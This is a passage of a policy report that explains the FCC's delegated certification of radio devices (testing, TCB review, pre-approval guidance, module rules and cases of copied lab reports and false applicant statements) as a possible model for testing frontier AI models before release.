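# Private certification of radio equipment by the FCC as a model for testing AI before release

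## What is delegated certification, and why did the FCC adopt it?

In delegated certification, a government requires a product to be approved before sale, and a private body approves it on the government's behalf. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, broadcasting and telecommunications, uses this system for phones, Wi-Fi routers, walkie-talkies and most other devices that transmit by radio. The FCC writes the technical rules, private laboratories test the devices, and private certifiers called Telecommunication Certification Bodies (TCBs) decide whether a device passes. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) lists 39 TCBs, 23 of them in the United States and 16 in seven other countries.

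### One camera, four activities

To test a home security camera that sends pictures over Wi-Fi, a laboratory measures how much power the camera's transmitter radiates, on which frequencies, and how much spills into neighbouring ones. The laboratory reports the results, but testing the camera does not itself give permission to sell it.

In certification, a TCB reads the report and the rest of the manufacturer's file and decides whether the camera meets the FCC's rules. If it does, the TCB issues a grant for that model. The company that holds the grant, called the grantee, is still answerable to the FCC for the camera.

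Accreditation means that a specialist assessment body has examined the laboratory or TCB, not the equipment, and found it competent and impartial for stated tasks. Recognition is the FCC's own decision to accept an accredited organisation's work, and the FCC can withdraw that recognition. The distinction matters because a properly accredited laboratory can still issue a bad report.

Trade officials call these activities conformity assessment, and not all of them involve an outsider. The camera contains both a radio transmitter and ordinary digital circuitry, which gives off weak radio noise as a by-product. A transmitter normally needs certification, while digital circuitry can go through the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, according to the FCC's guide to the procedures. Certification is third-party assessment, in which somebody other than the seller reviews the evidence and can refuse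 approval. Under the Supplier's Declaration, the supplier itself takes responsibility for compliance. It files no application, the product appears in no FCC database, and the law does not require it to use an accredited laboratory. It must still have a party in the United States who is responsible for the product, and must provide a test report if the FCC asks.

A grant of certification comes before sale and normally rests on tests of a single representative sample, a method known as type testing. Those tests cannot show what the factory will ship two years later, so the system also includes post-market surveillance, in which a TCB tests samples of products it has already certified. The FCC can also demand samples itself.

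### Why a radio needs approval at all

A camera that transmits on the wrong frequency, or too strongly on the right one, may work well for its owner while interfering with a neighbour's wireless network or garage door opener, or at worst with an emergency radio channel. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside the sale an externality. The buyer has no reason to return the camera, and the neighbour usually doesn't know where the interference comes from, so the manufacturer is less likely to lose customers than if the defect affected the buyer.

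Congress dealt with the problem in *Public Law 90-379* (1968), which added section 302 to the Communications Act and gave the FCC power to regulate the manufacture, import, sale, shipment and use of devices that cause harmful interference. The current version of the section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 302a* (2020), forbids anyone to make, import, sell, ship or use a device that breaks the FCC's interference rules. In its May 1998 proposal, *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1998), the FCC described the purpose as making sure that devices meet standards to control interference "before they reach the market".

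Two choices that the FCC made in April 1998, and explained in *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1998), partly explain why it requires some equipment to be approved before sale. It let makers of several kinds of broadcast and microwave transmitter approve their own products, partly because each transmitter operates under a licence, so staff could find the licensee and resolve any interference. It declined to do the same for the keyless-entry transmitters in cars, because so many were in use that a non-compliant design could do widespread harm. Wi-Fi cameras present a similar problem, because nobody holds a licence for them and the FCC would have no list of owners to call once a few hundred thousand were in people's homes.

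Over the years, certification has expanded to cover limits on human exposure to radio energy and the compatibility of handsets with hearing aids. Rules from 2022 also bar the certification of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security.

### When the FCC approved devices itself

At the start of 1998, the FCC had five procedures for authorizing equipment. Under the two strictest, type acceptance and certification, the manufacturer or importer submitted a technical description and a test report for FCC staff to review. Notification required an application but normally no test report. The other two, declaration of conformity and verification, were forms of self-approval, and only the first required tests at an accredited laboratory.

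Even under the strict procedures, FCC staff mostly reviewed paperwork. They could request a sample and test it, but the manufacturer or a private laboratory had usually already taken the measurements. Private parties had done most of the testing all along, so when the FCC later delegated certification, it handed over the decision on whether to approve equipment.

The FCC first reduced the number of applications it had to review. *Streamline the Equipment Authorization Process* (1997) set out the conditions under which the FCC thought prior review was no longer worthwhile: products met the technical requirements with little difficulty, test methods were widely understood, questions of interpretation seldom arose, and the record of compliance was excellent. The FCC moved consumer microwave ovens and video recorders to self-approval for reasons like these. Motorola asked for the same treatment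 for Family Radio Service sets, which are low-power walkie-talkies for the general public, arguing that the designs were well established. The FCC refused because the service dated only from 1996, and two years was too short to show a history of compliance.

In the same order, the FCC merged type acceptance into certification and abolished notification, which left certification and two forms of self-approval. (In 2017 the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity replaced both forms of self-approval.) The FCC expected the changes to cut the number of applications by about half. Certification was still required for a "core group" of equipment that had a high risk of non-compliance, could disrupt safety and other communication services, or needed checks on radio exposure. The FCC wanted to keep outside approval for these products but did not insist on giving it itself.

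### The 1998 order

Congress had given the FCC the legal power to delegate certification two years earlier, in 1996, by adding subsection (e) to section 302. Under it the FCC may authorise private organisations to test and certify equipment, set the qualifications and standards for them, and accept their certification as "prima facie evidence" of compliance, meaning evidence that suffices until someone rebuts it. A private certificate therefore need not bind the FCC, which can look at the same device later and reach the opposite conclusion.

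The FCC used the power in an order adopted on 17 December 1998, also titled *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1998). The order created the TCBs and let manufacturers apply either to one of them or to the FCC. The FCC's official summary, *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1999), lists speed first among the reasons. Manufacturers could choose a certifier with a shorter processing time, and competition among certifiers would keep fees reasonable.

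The FCC also had a trade reason for adopting delegated certification. The United States had concluded a mutual recognition agreement with the European Community, under which each side would accept product approvals from the other's certifiers. The FCC released its proposal for TCBs on 18 May 1998, the date of the agreement. If private bodies in Europe were going to approve equipment for the American market, it made sense to let private bodies in the United States do so too.

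The third reason was that reviewing fewer applications would free FCC staff to pursue equipment that broke the rules. Several commenters had argued that the new system would be only as good as the FCC's ability to enforce its rules. The FCC agreed and promised to "redirect resources toward enforcement of the rules", but it did not commit to a specific number of staff or inspections.

Most of the 36 parties that filed comments were in favour, but there were objections. The network equipment maker Cisco and the trade group ITI wanted more self-declaration instead. ITI argued that an authorization programme can succeed without prior approval, which mostly delays products. SEA, another commenter, feared that certifiers would retest everything to prove their impartiality and charge manufacturers for it. Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, thought that foreign certifiers might not be impartial.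 PCTEST wanted to keep TCBs away from products that needed an evaluation of radio exposure, since few laboratories had experience of the tests and the procedures were still under development. The FCC answered that it would let a TCB certify such products only if the TCB could show the right expertise, which addressed the shortage of experience more than the unfinished procedures.

The FCC also limited what TCBs could do. They could not waive rules or certify new or unique equipment for which rules did not exist or did not clearly apply. They had to report apparent violations rather than punish them, because neither the statute nor the trade agreements provided for private bodies to act as enforcement agents. A manufacturer unhappy with a TCB's decision could take it to the FCC. Manufacturers could not become TCBs themselves, because ISO/IEC Guide 65, the international standard that the FCC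 adopted for certifiers, bars a certifier from designing or supplying the kind of product it certifies.

### The 2014 order

The FCC began by designating thirteen TCBs, according to *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Procedure*, a note on the website of the law firm Wiley. By fiscal year 2011, TCBs were certifying about 98 per cent of the products submitted for approval, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15 of the Commission’s Rules* (2013). In that document the FCC proposed to stop issuing grants altogether, partly so that staff could concentrate on enforcing the rules, overseeing the TCBs and auditing samples of what they approved. The FCC had first made this argument fifteen years earlier, and it still described the shift to enforcement as a future benefit.

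The FCC adopted the change on 17 December 2014, sixteen years after the first order, in *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2014). From 13 July 2015, the effective date given in the Federal Register's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015), TCBs granted every certification. They already handled nearly all the routine work, so the main change was to the remaining two per cent, which included equipment the FCC had kept for itself because the technology was new or the rules were unclear. The FCC replaced its own review of this equipment with pre-approval guidance, which requires a TCB to consult FCC staff before it certifies any type of device on a published list.

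Two groups with a direct interest in preventing radio interference objected to the plan. The ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators, urged the FCC not to delegate more authority so quickly, and claimed that TCBs had already issued numerous incorrect grants. The National Association of Broadcasters wanted the FCC to keep certifying the reserved equipment itself, because that equipment could cause harmful interference. The FCC fairly replied that the ARRL had named only one alleged case and had admitted that its evidence was anecdotal. But the FCC's own assurance that TCBs had "generally done an excellent job" also rested on experience, so the exchange did not establish how often TCBs issued incorrect grants.

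The order also required accreditation of every laboratory that tests equipment for certification. Until then, a personal computer that its maker could approve by declaration had to go through an accredited laboratory, but a mobile phone did not, even though it needed certification. Laboratories that tested unlicensed transmitters for certification only had to be on an FCC list, and for many licensed transmitters they did not need even that. The most likely explanation is that certification already included a second review of the test data. With the FCC no longer routinely reviewing applications, more depended on the quality of the report that reached the TCB. The accreditation requirement took full effect later than the rest of the order because the FCC extended the laboratories' deadline in June 2016, in an order on reconsideration under the same title, *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15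 of the Commission's Rules*.

### From radios to AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the current limit of capability. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, which a company, called the frontier developer, produces by training on enormous amounts of text and other data. Software such as ChatGPT or Claude runs the model to answer questions, write programs or carry out long tasks on a computer. An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It may test what the model can do (such as finding and exploiting security holes in software), how it behaves when unsupervised, or how well its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

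Pre-deployment testing is testing a model before its developer puts it into use. "Before deployment" is less precise than "before sale" is for a camera, because a developer may use a model internally, then offer it to a few customers, and then release it to the public.

The argument for an outside check on AI models begins, as it does for radio, with harm to people who don't use the product. A thief can use a model to empty the bank account of someone who has never used it, just as the camera can affect a neighbour who never bought it. But the FCC had been running authorization procedures for more than 25 years when it created the TCBs, and no regulator has a comparable record with frontier AI. The FCC delegated a decision that its own staff knew how to make, based on limits already in writing, and it kept decisions about new technology for itself for another sixteen years. Which parts of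 its arrangement would carry over to outside testing of AI models before release, and which work only because the product is a radio?

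## How does a radio device get certified?

The FCC's *Approval Guide* lists the steps, in order, for a company that wants to sell the Wi-Fi camera in the United States. The company finds out which rules apply, chooses an approval procedure, has the camera tested, obtains approval, labels the product and keeps records. If it later changes the design, it may need approval again. Most of the legal detail is in Part 2 of the FCC's rules, which the website CustomsMobile reproduced as they stood in August 2026.

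### Two procedures for one camera

A Supplier's Declaration of Conformity covers the camera's digital circuitry. For this, the maker measures the radio noise, or pays someone else to, and keeps a file. Part 2 requires the file to record who did the tests, when and with what equipment, and to include photographs of the set-up that gave the highest reading. The tester and a company official both sign it.

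The FCC has been reconsidering how much to rely on these declarations. Its April order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), did not adopt a proposal to require accredited laboratories for them but left the question open. In July the FCC proposed tightening the procedure, according to a summary on LexBlog (2026).

A maker can choose certification for the whole camera, but some companies have no choice. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and suppliers that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. A company named on the list as a producer of such equipment must seek certification even for products that would otherwise qualify for a declaration or need no authorization.

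### What the laboratory measures

To get the transmitter certified, the maker must have it tested by an accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises. Suppose the camera transmits in the 2.4 GHz band, which runs from 2,400 to 2,483.5 MHz. Part 15 of the FCC's rules, which covers unlicensed devices, limits a Wi-Fi transmitter in this band to one watt, measured where the signal enters the antenna. An engineer replaces the antenna with a cable to a power meter, sets the transmitter to its highest power and takes readings near the bottom, middle and top of the band. If the antenna concentrates the signal by more than 6 decibels (about fourfold) in one direction, the power limit falls by the number of decibels above 6.

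The camera must also keep its signal out of neighbouring frequencies. Satellite telephones use the band just above 2,483.5 MHz, where Part 15 limits the camera to an average field strength of 500 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres. A transmitter radiating about 75 billionths of a watt evenly in all directions would produce a field of that strength. Brief peaks may be ten times stronger.

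The measurement method comes from C63.10, a standard of the American National Standards Institute. The engineer puts the camera on a non-conducting table in a test chamber and sets up a receiving antenna three metres away. The table turns through a full circle while the antenna moves up and down between one and four metres, because the camera radiates more strongly in some directions than in others. The engineer scans once with the antenna horizontal and once with it vertical. The camera passes if the highest reading is within the limit.

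Reflections from the walls could distort the result, so the laboratory must also validate the chamber. Part 2 names the standards for validation and requires the laboratory to repeat it at least every three years. The test report must state the procedure, date, place and unit tested, and include sample calculations that show how the engineer converted raw readings into figures comparable with the limit. The person who performed or supervised the tests signs the data and attests to their accuracy.

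The rules allow for products that no published method fits. The applicant must then describe in detail the measurements it made, and the certifier has to judge the method as well as the result.

### The application and the signed statement

The maker next registers with the FCC, obtains a code that identifies it in its applications, and files with a TCB of its choice. The file for the camera contains the test report, a circuit diagram, a description of how the device works, the user instructions, and photographs of the outside, the inside and the test set-up. If the camera also uses certain 5 GHz Wi-Fi channels, the maker must describe the security measures that prevent unauthorized changes to the radio settings.

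An officer or authorized representative of the maker must sign a statement that everything in the application is true and correct "to the best of its knowledge and belief". The maker must also sign a statement about the Covered List and name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers on its behalf. The agent serves for at least a year after the maker stops selling and importing the camera.

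These statements make the applicant answerable for facts that the TCB may be unable to check from a test report. The FCC warned in its April 2026 order that an inaccurate statement made without a reasonable basis can break its rules even if the applicant did not mean to deceive. LexBlog reported that the July 2026 proposals would require applicants to disclose more about their supply chains.

### The certifier's decision

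To grant the application, the TCB must find the camera "capable of complying" with the rules. It must also find that approval would serve the public interest, a judgement that statutes usually leave to a public authority. Either the TCB or the FCC can ask for a sample to test before approval.

Part 2 distinguishes laboratories from certifiers by what they do. A TCB may do the testing itself or rely on an outside laboratory, but it must not outsource the review or the certification decision. It must accept test data from any recognised laboratory, subject to the international standard for certifiers, and must not repeat tests unnecessarily. It remains responsible for any outside testing it relies on and must oversee that testing, partly by periodically auditing products the laboratories have tested.

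The ban on repeating tests unnecessarily saves the maker from paying for them twice, which one commenter feared in 1998. It also lets a TCB approve a camera it has never measured, based on another organisation's report. The two organisations do not have to be independent of each other. In April 2026 the FCC considered barring TCBs from reviewing tests by laboratories under the same ownership or control. It did not adopt the idea but kept the record open.

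A TCB can grant an application or dismiss it, for example if the maker didn't send a sample. Only the FCC can formally deny an application, and it must give its reasons. The grant names both the TCB that approved the camera and the FCC as the issuing authority, and the FCC makes the final decision in any dispute.

For 30 days after the grant, either the TCB that issued it or the FCC may set it aside if it does not comply with the requirements or if the applicant asks. The TCB must tell the applicant and the FCC when this happens. After 30 days, the TCB can still report a mistake but can no longer set the grant aside, and the FCC must use its formal revocation procedure.

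### The public file and the label

Before it grants or dismisses an application, the TCB must send the FCC an electronic copy of the application and all the exhibits. The grant takes effect when it appears on the FCC's website. From then on, anyone can look up the camera by its FCC identifier, read the material that the FCC has not agreed to keep confidential, and check the test report against the product.

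The applicant has to request confidentiality, and the TCB forwards the request with the file. Under the FCC's practice, makers can keep circuit diagrams and descriptions of how the device works confidential indefinitely. They can hold back photographs and the user manual for up to 180 days, so that the filing does not reveal a product before its launch. Test reports are public, so anyone can inspect the evidence that the device complies.

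The database is old and awkward to search. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, told the FCC in 2024 that investigating evasion of the rules would require a modern database. In April 2026, the FCC asked the public what features such a database should have.

The FCC identifier combines the maker's code with a product code of up to 14 characters that the maker chooses. Part 2 requires a permanent label that the buyer can see when buying the device, and a grant is valid only for correctly labelled devices. A product with a screen can show the identifier there instead, no more than three steps into the settings menu. A camera without a screen can show its identifier on another device's screen, such as a phone's, if the camera works only with a device that has one. The camera or its packaging still needs some visible identification for importers and shops.

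Online shoppers cannot check a device's packaging for its identifier before buying, so the FCC has extended its rules to online marketplaces. According to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter, these marketplaces must prominently display the identifier of a certified device at the point of sale, with exceptions for small sellers and existing listings.

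The grant behind the label means only that the maker has shown the camera can meet the FCC's technical standards, provided that nobody makes an unauthorized change and the owner maintains and operates it properly. Advertisers may not suggest that it means more. The maker warrants that every unit it sells under the grant will match the tested sample, within the variation expected in mass production. It must keep its design drawings, production-test procedures and test results until a year after it stops selling the camera, or longer if the FCC opens an investigation.

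### When the certifier must ask the FCC

A camera that uses only 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi is usually certified without any FCC employee reviewing it. If the maker adds one of the newer forms of Wi-Fi that operate around 6 GHz, the TCB must first seek pre-approval guidance from the FCC. According to the FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Best Practices to Implement the Fast-Track Priority Review* (2026), a notice from its engineering staff, this guidance is for equipment on which the FCC has not yet settled specific guidelines. Such equipment may include new technologies, products under new rules and technologies that keep causing problems in testing.

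The FCC's list includes push-to-talk radios, portable transmitters that operate above 6 GHz, and devices that adjust their antennas or output power while transmitting. It also includes devices whose makers rely on computer simulation to show that radio exposure is within the limits. A modern smartphone may fall into several of these categories.

For a listed device, Part 2 sets out these steps:

1. The TCB reviews the application, identifies the issues on which it needs guidance, and sends the FCC the relevant exhibits with a description of those issues.
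2. The TCB completes its review in line with the FCC's guidance.
3. The FCC may ask for a sample and test it.
4. The TCB submits the full application and asks the FCC to agree to a grant.
5. The FCC agrees, asks for more information or testing, or tells the TCB that it cannot certify the device.

The TCB still signs the grant, but the FCC can veto it. The FCC therefore delegates much less authority over this equipment than over the ordinary camera. Certification also depends more on the FCC's capacity. The Consumer Technology Association's *Best Practices to Implement the Fast-Track Priority Review Process* (2026), a letter from the electronics industry's trade body, notes that during a government shutdown, ordinary certification continues but applications that need guidance stop.

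The size of this workload and the time it takes are unclear because the April 2026 order contradicts itself. In one passage, the FCC reports that its laboratory processed 1,202 guidance items in 2025 and that the queue can take several months. In its cost analysis, it counts about 3,369 guidance applications for the same year and says a typical review takes two to six weeks. The order does not reconcile the figures. Different units of counting do not obviously explain the gap, because one device can raise several guidance items, so items should outnumber applications.

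### The faster queue

In the same order, the FCC created a faster route through pre-approval guidance for equipment tested in "Trusted Test Labs". These are recognised laboratories in the United States, or in places that have a mutual recognition agreement with the United States or a trade agreement promising equal treatment for each side's testers. Applications from these laboratories go into a separate, shorter queue, and fewer categories of equipment tested there will need guidance. The change took effect on 15 June 2026, but FCC staff had begun only in late May to ask which categories to drop and how to handle a device tested partly in a trusted laboratory and partly elsewhere.

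The reasons the FCC gave were mostly about security and law enforcement. A laboratory sees confidential details of a product before launch, and the FCC thought that the risk of theft was greatest for new technology. It also wanted testers whom it could compel to answer questions. And it hoped to draw work back from elsewhere. In 2024, laboratories in the United States had tested only 3.6 per cent of newly approved devices, and those in countries with mutual recognition agreements another 12.5 per cent. (Chinese laboratories tested more than 82 per cent of the devices approved in 2025, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, and the FCC voted in October 2026 to exclude them. The ban is due to take effect in December 2028, as reported in Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).)

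None of these reasons directly concerns the technical problem that pre-approval guidance exists to solve. If nobody is sure how to measure a new kind of antenna, a laboratory in Ohio may be as unsure as one in Shenzhen. The FCC can learn from a laboratory's location whom it can question if something goes wrong, and perhaps how safe the maker's secrets are, but much less about whether the test method is right.

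The Consumer Technology Association proposed that once a trusted laboratory had obtained approval in a category, later applications in that category would skip guidance unless they raised a new issue, needed a waiver or required a new reading of the rules. The FCC would also regularly remove categories that had been on the list for more than two years without significant changes in guidance or policy. The association's candidates for removal from the trusted laboratories' list included 6 GHz Wi-Fi, antenna tuning and changes in transmitter power. During government shutdowns, it wanted TCBs to issue conditional grants that FCC staff could review when they returned.

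The association represents companies that gain from quicker approval, but it is right that a list meant for immature test methods should shrink as the methods mature. Neither side gave a figure for how often FCC review catches a mistake that both the laboratory and the TCB missed. The FCC has told its staff to publish data on how long guidance takes, but data on the errors found would be more useful for deciding which categories can safely come off the list.

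The expected savings are modest, at about $770,000 a year. By the FCC's larger count, about 579 applications in 2025 came through laboratories and certifiers in the United States, and 1,442 more came through trusted laboratories abroad. The FCC assumed that a tenth of these would benefit and that each would save 32 hours of an engineer's time. It left out the value of getting products to market sooner, which is probably the main attraction for manufacturers. By the same figures, trusted laboratories already account for about three-fifths of guidance applications, so a priority queue open to all of them would include most applications.

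### Changing a certified camera

Manufacturers often change components and software, and a full application for every change would be impractical, so Part 2 allows three classes of permissive change without a new certification.

| Change to the camera | Treatment | What the grantee must do |
|---|---|---|
| A new part that makes the reported radio performance no worse | Class I | File nothing |
| A new part that makes the reported performance worse, but still within the limits | Class II | File test results and wait for acceptance before selling the changed camera |
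| Software that takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequencies, type of signal or maximum power | Class III | File a description and test results, and wait for acceptance before loading the software |
| New circuitry that alters the basic frequency control, the basic modulator or the maximum power | Not permissive | Apply for a new certification |

In a software-defined radio, software can change the main characteristics of the transmission. The maker must ensure that only approved software can be loaded. The maker can use Class III only if it has made no Class II changes to the approved device, so it cannot combine the two kinds of change under one grant. A software update that increases unwanted emissions also needs a Class III filing or a new certification, even if the maker did not intend to change the signal.

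Software that doesn't affect the radio emissions needs no filing, and someone other than the grantee may install it. The maker could add face recognition to the camera or replace its whole operating system without telling the FCC, as long as the radio signal stayed the same. That is reasonable for a rule about interference, because it regulates a narrow property that a laboratory can measure separately from everything else the camera does.

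The maker judges whether a change belongs in Class I and files nothing if it does, so no outsider checks that judgement at the time. The maker must keep a record of changes that may affect compliance, and the FCC can demand that record. If another company modifies the camera without the grantee's authority, that company becomes responsible for the modified product.

### Certifying a module once

The camera maker may not need to certify a transmitter of its own. It can buy a Wi-Fi module, a small circuit board containing a complete radio, from a manufacturer that has already had the module certified. The same module can then go into cameras, thermostats and washing machines without a separate certification for each.

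Section 15.212 of the FCC's rules sets the conditions for certifying a radio module separately from the product that will contain it. The module must have shielding around its radio circuitry, its own power supply regulation, and a buffer on its data inputs, so that the surrounding product cannot easily disturb the signal. It must have a permanently attached antenna or a special connector for an approved antenna. The laboratory tests the module outside any finished product. The module must also meet the radio-exposure rules and come with installation instructions, and the finished product must state that it contains the module and give the module's FCC identifier.

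A module that does not meet all the conditions, for example because it has no shielding, can receive a limited approval. The manufacturer must show how it will control the final installation, and the grant restricts the module to stated products or circumstances.

The camera maker must still follow the installation instructions and make sure that the finished camera complies, including the digital circuitry covered by the maker's own declaration. Part 2 requires tests of a combined system with all its devices working, and with all the transmitters on if they are designed to operate at the same time. Two radios that each pass alone might produce unwanted signals when they operate together. If the camera maker fits an antenna that the module's grant does not cover, it can no longer rely on that grant alone.

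Reusing modules can also spread security problems, since a prohibited module could end up inside hundreds of otherwise acceptable devices. Part 2 now bars authorization of any product that contains a modular transmitter on the Covered List. The July 2026 order extended the prohibition to devices with "smart" or logic-bearing components from companies on the list, according to LexBlog. The camera maker therefore has to check who made a certified module as well as how it performed in the laboratory.

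## How have tests and certificates been faked or gamed?

The FCC's system can fail at five points. A laboratory can issue a false report. An applicant can lie about something that no laboratory measures. The product on sale can behave differently from the tested sample. A seller can skip certification. And a product that passes every test can cause harm that the tests do not cover.

### Copied test reports

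In March 2026, FCC staff asked SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, why its reports on different products contained the same test data. The laboratory was accredited, and the FCC had recognised it in 2021. About 300 applications had relied on its reports. The laboratory had certified that the data in each report were accurate, according to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026).

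The FCC's letter named 11 devices. SLG-CPC did not dispute the findings, and it volunteered 21 more identifiers for which it had submitted "identical reports". It said the root cause was "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures carried out by review staff". Poor review would explain why nobody stopped the copied reports from leaving the laboratory, but not who made them or why.

The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) made the case public on 9 June and put the total at 33 device identifiers. Three appear twice in its list, so the true number is 30, or about a tenth of the laboratory's applications. The announcement described the products as "often" wholly different from one another, while the order described them as wholly different without that qualifier. Both devices in one pair carry the same company's code, so they might contain the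 same radio. Most of the other matches link products from different companies, which rules out that innocent explanation.

Six weeks later the FCC opened a similar case against a much larger laboratory, Shenzhen STS Test Services, whose reports had supported about 4,100 applications since 2017. Another *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) describes identical test data in reports for different products, such as a smartphone and two car diagnostic tools, a small PC and a pair of wireless earbuds, and a tablet, a headset and a sleep monitor. The FCC counted at least 40 false reports. Its list contains 38 different identifiers, just under one per cent of the laboratory's applications. Every match involves products from different companies, so the copying probably began at the laboratory and not with a client.

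STS blamed its engineers and reviewers. It said that as the workload grew, the engineers had reused an earlier report as a template and forgotten to replace the attached data and images. If that were the only mistake, the laboratory's files should still have contained the correct measurements. But STS also told the FCC that its "original record data" contained duplicates, which suggests that the problem went beyond careless editing. Some of these products may never have been measured.

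The wording of STS's reply is rough, and the FCC has reached only tentative conclusions in both cases. The FCC may not need to prove that anyone meant to deceive, because the legal test it applied counts "careless disregard" of the rules as wilful. Neither order reports a retest of any of the devices, so they may well comply with the limits, but the copied reports provide no evidence that they do.

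The laboratories' own reviewers should have caught the copies first. The certifiers (TCBs) were the next check, though the FCC does not mention them in either order. A TCB should have had the whole application file and could have noticed a mismatch within it, such as a photograph of the wrong product. A carefully copied table of readings would be harder to spot, because it would look like the table for any other device that passed. To recognise it, the TCB would have needed another report with the same readings, which might have gone to a different TCB months earlier.

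The FCC was in a better position to find matches because TCBs send it the test data for every device they certify. Software could compare each new report with all earlier ones. In May 2026 the FCC asked for comments on modernising its data analysis, and a search for duplicates would be an obvious thing to include.

The two cases give a rate of false reports of about ten per cent at one laboratory and one per cent at the other. These figures cannot be used to estimate the rate at other recognised laboratories, because the FCC did not explain how it had picked these two or how many others it had searched. The counts are also minimums for SLG-CPC and STS, because they include only copied results. A laboratory that invented a new set of readings, or altered a few digits in an old one, would leave no exact match to find.

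The headline of In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Withdraws Recognition of Testing Lab Filing False Test Results* is premature. The June order only opened the case against SLG-CPC and gave the laboratory 35 days, until 14 July, to argue that it should keep its recognition. A week after that deadline, the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026) still described the case as a proceeding the agency had begun, and it announced no decision. Even if both laboratories keep their recognition for now, they will lose it when the ban on Chinese laboratories takes effect in December 2028.

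### False statements by the applicant

A laboratory can measure a camera's power without knowing who made the camera, where it came from or whom to contact about it. The system relies on the applicant's signed statements for those facts.

In November 2024 the FCC proposed a fine of $734,872 against Eken, a Hong Kong company that makes video doorbells, alleging that the address of the company's agent in the United States was false. The agent matters most when something has gone wrong with a device and the FCC needs to reach a foreign company. A false address may therefore cause no difficulty for years, then block the kind of investigation the agent is required for.

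The TCB should have caught this, because it receives the agent's details with the application. It could have sent a letter to the agent's address and waited for a reply before issuing the grant.

A drone company, Odyssey Robot, told a more important lie, about whether its equipment was eligible for certification. In December 2025 the FCC put foreign-made drones on the Covered List, with some exceptions, so new models could no longer get certification. Odyssey obtained certification in 2026 for a drone and its remote controller by stating that the equipment was not covered. The company declared that it had designed and manufactured the product in California and that eTak Worldwide, a Texas company, had assembled it. Odyssey told the FCC that the declaration was "accurate and true to the best of our knowledge".

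eTak recycles electronics. It does not make drones, and it had no record of any dealings with Odyssey. On 5 June 2026 a security researcher, Konrad Iturbe, published allegations that Odyssey's statements were false. The FCC opened its case on 21 July and cancelled both approvals on 11 August in the FCC's *Order of Revocation* (2026). McNabb (2026), in *FCC Revokes Drone Approvals After U.S. Assembler Denies Any Connection*, also reported eTak's denial.

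The technical tests may have been sound. TÜV Rheinland's laboratory in Shenzhen carried them out, and the reports gave that location. Testing in China might have raised a question about a drone supposedly made in California and assembled in Texas, but it was weak evidence of a lie because Chinese laboratories then tested most of the devices sold in the United States. Phoning eTak would have been a far more useful check.

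The certifier was responsible for making that call. DroneXL (2026) points to an October 2025 order in which the FCC described TCBs as responsible for non-technical requirements too, including the ban on covered equipment. But TCBs are staffed largely by people who know how to read radio measurements, and investigating a supply chain takes different skills. The rules also let a certifier accept a signed statement that looks plausible. The FCC has since directed its staff to create a single list of prohibited companies for TCBs to check. The list would help catch a prohibited company that applies under its own name, but not a new company that hides where its product was made.

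The FCC can revoke an approval quickly if the applicant falsely stated that its equipment was not covered. Other false statements, such as Eken's, go through a longer process. The FCC called the Odyssey case its first revocation proceeding against a drone company that had tried to evade the ban. The ban was then seven months old, and the case began with an outsider's research, so we can infer little from it about how many others have tried. Estimating that number would require checking a random sample of applicants' statements, and nobody has published the results of such a check.

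### Products that differ from the tested sample

Certification normally rests on one sample, which the manufacturer supplies. A dishonest manufacturer could give that sample better shielding than the factory will use, and even an honest one could later switch to a cheaper part in the mistaken belief that it won't worsen radio performance. In software-controlled equipment, the owner may be able to change the transmitter's behaviour simply by using a menu.

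In August 2016, TP-Link, a Chinese maker of Wi-Fi routers, settled an FCC case over routers that could transmit at higher power than the agency had approved. Countries set different limits on Wi-Fi power, so a manufacturer that sells one router worldwide often gives it a country setting that determines how strongly it transmits. Some TP-Link routers sold in the United States let the owner select another country, which could raise the power above the approved level on some channels in the 2.4 GHz band. TP-Link admitted the violation and paid $200,000.

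This could happen without a faked measurement, because a laboratory that tested the router on its American setting could have obtained a correct result and still missed the problem. The engineer is supposed to test a transmitter at its highest power, but the highest power the engineer finds depends on which menus he or she tries. The laboratory should have found the country setting if the sample contained it. The TCB could also have caught the problem, since it received the user instructions and could have asked whether the owner could change the country.

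If the setting was missing from the sample and appeared only in the routers on sale, post-market surveillance should have found it, though someone would have had to look for the menu and not just repeat the original measurements. Surveillance is also weakened because a TCB may ask the grant holder to supply the sample, as the FCC noted in its April 2026 order. A company that prepared a special unit for the first test can then prepare another. Buying the sample from a shop avoids that problem.

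A stricter lock on the software would have prevented the owner from raising the power, but such a lock can also prevent useful changes. Many enthusiasts replace a router's software with their own, sometimes to fix security flaws after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. When the FCC tightened its rules on 5 GHz radios, some manufacturers blocked all outside software, including software that did not affect the radio. As part of the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers on ways to let owners install other software while keeping the radio within its limits.

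The TP-Link case shows that certified products can operate outside their approved limits without any physical modification, but not how many do. Estimating that would require testing products bought at random, in every setting an owner can access, and the settlement was not based on such tests.

### Sale without certification

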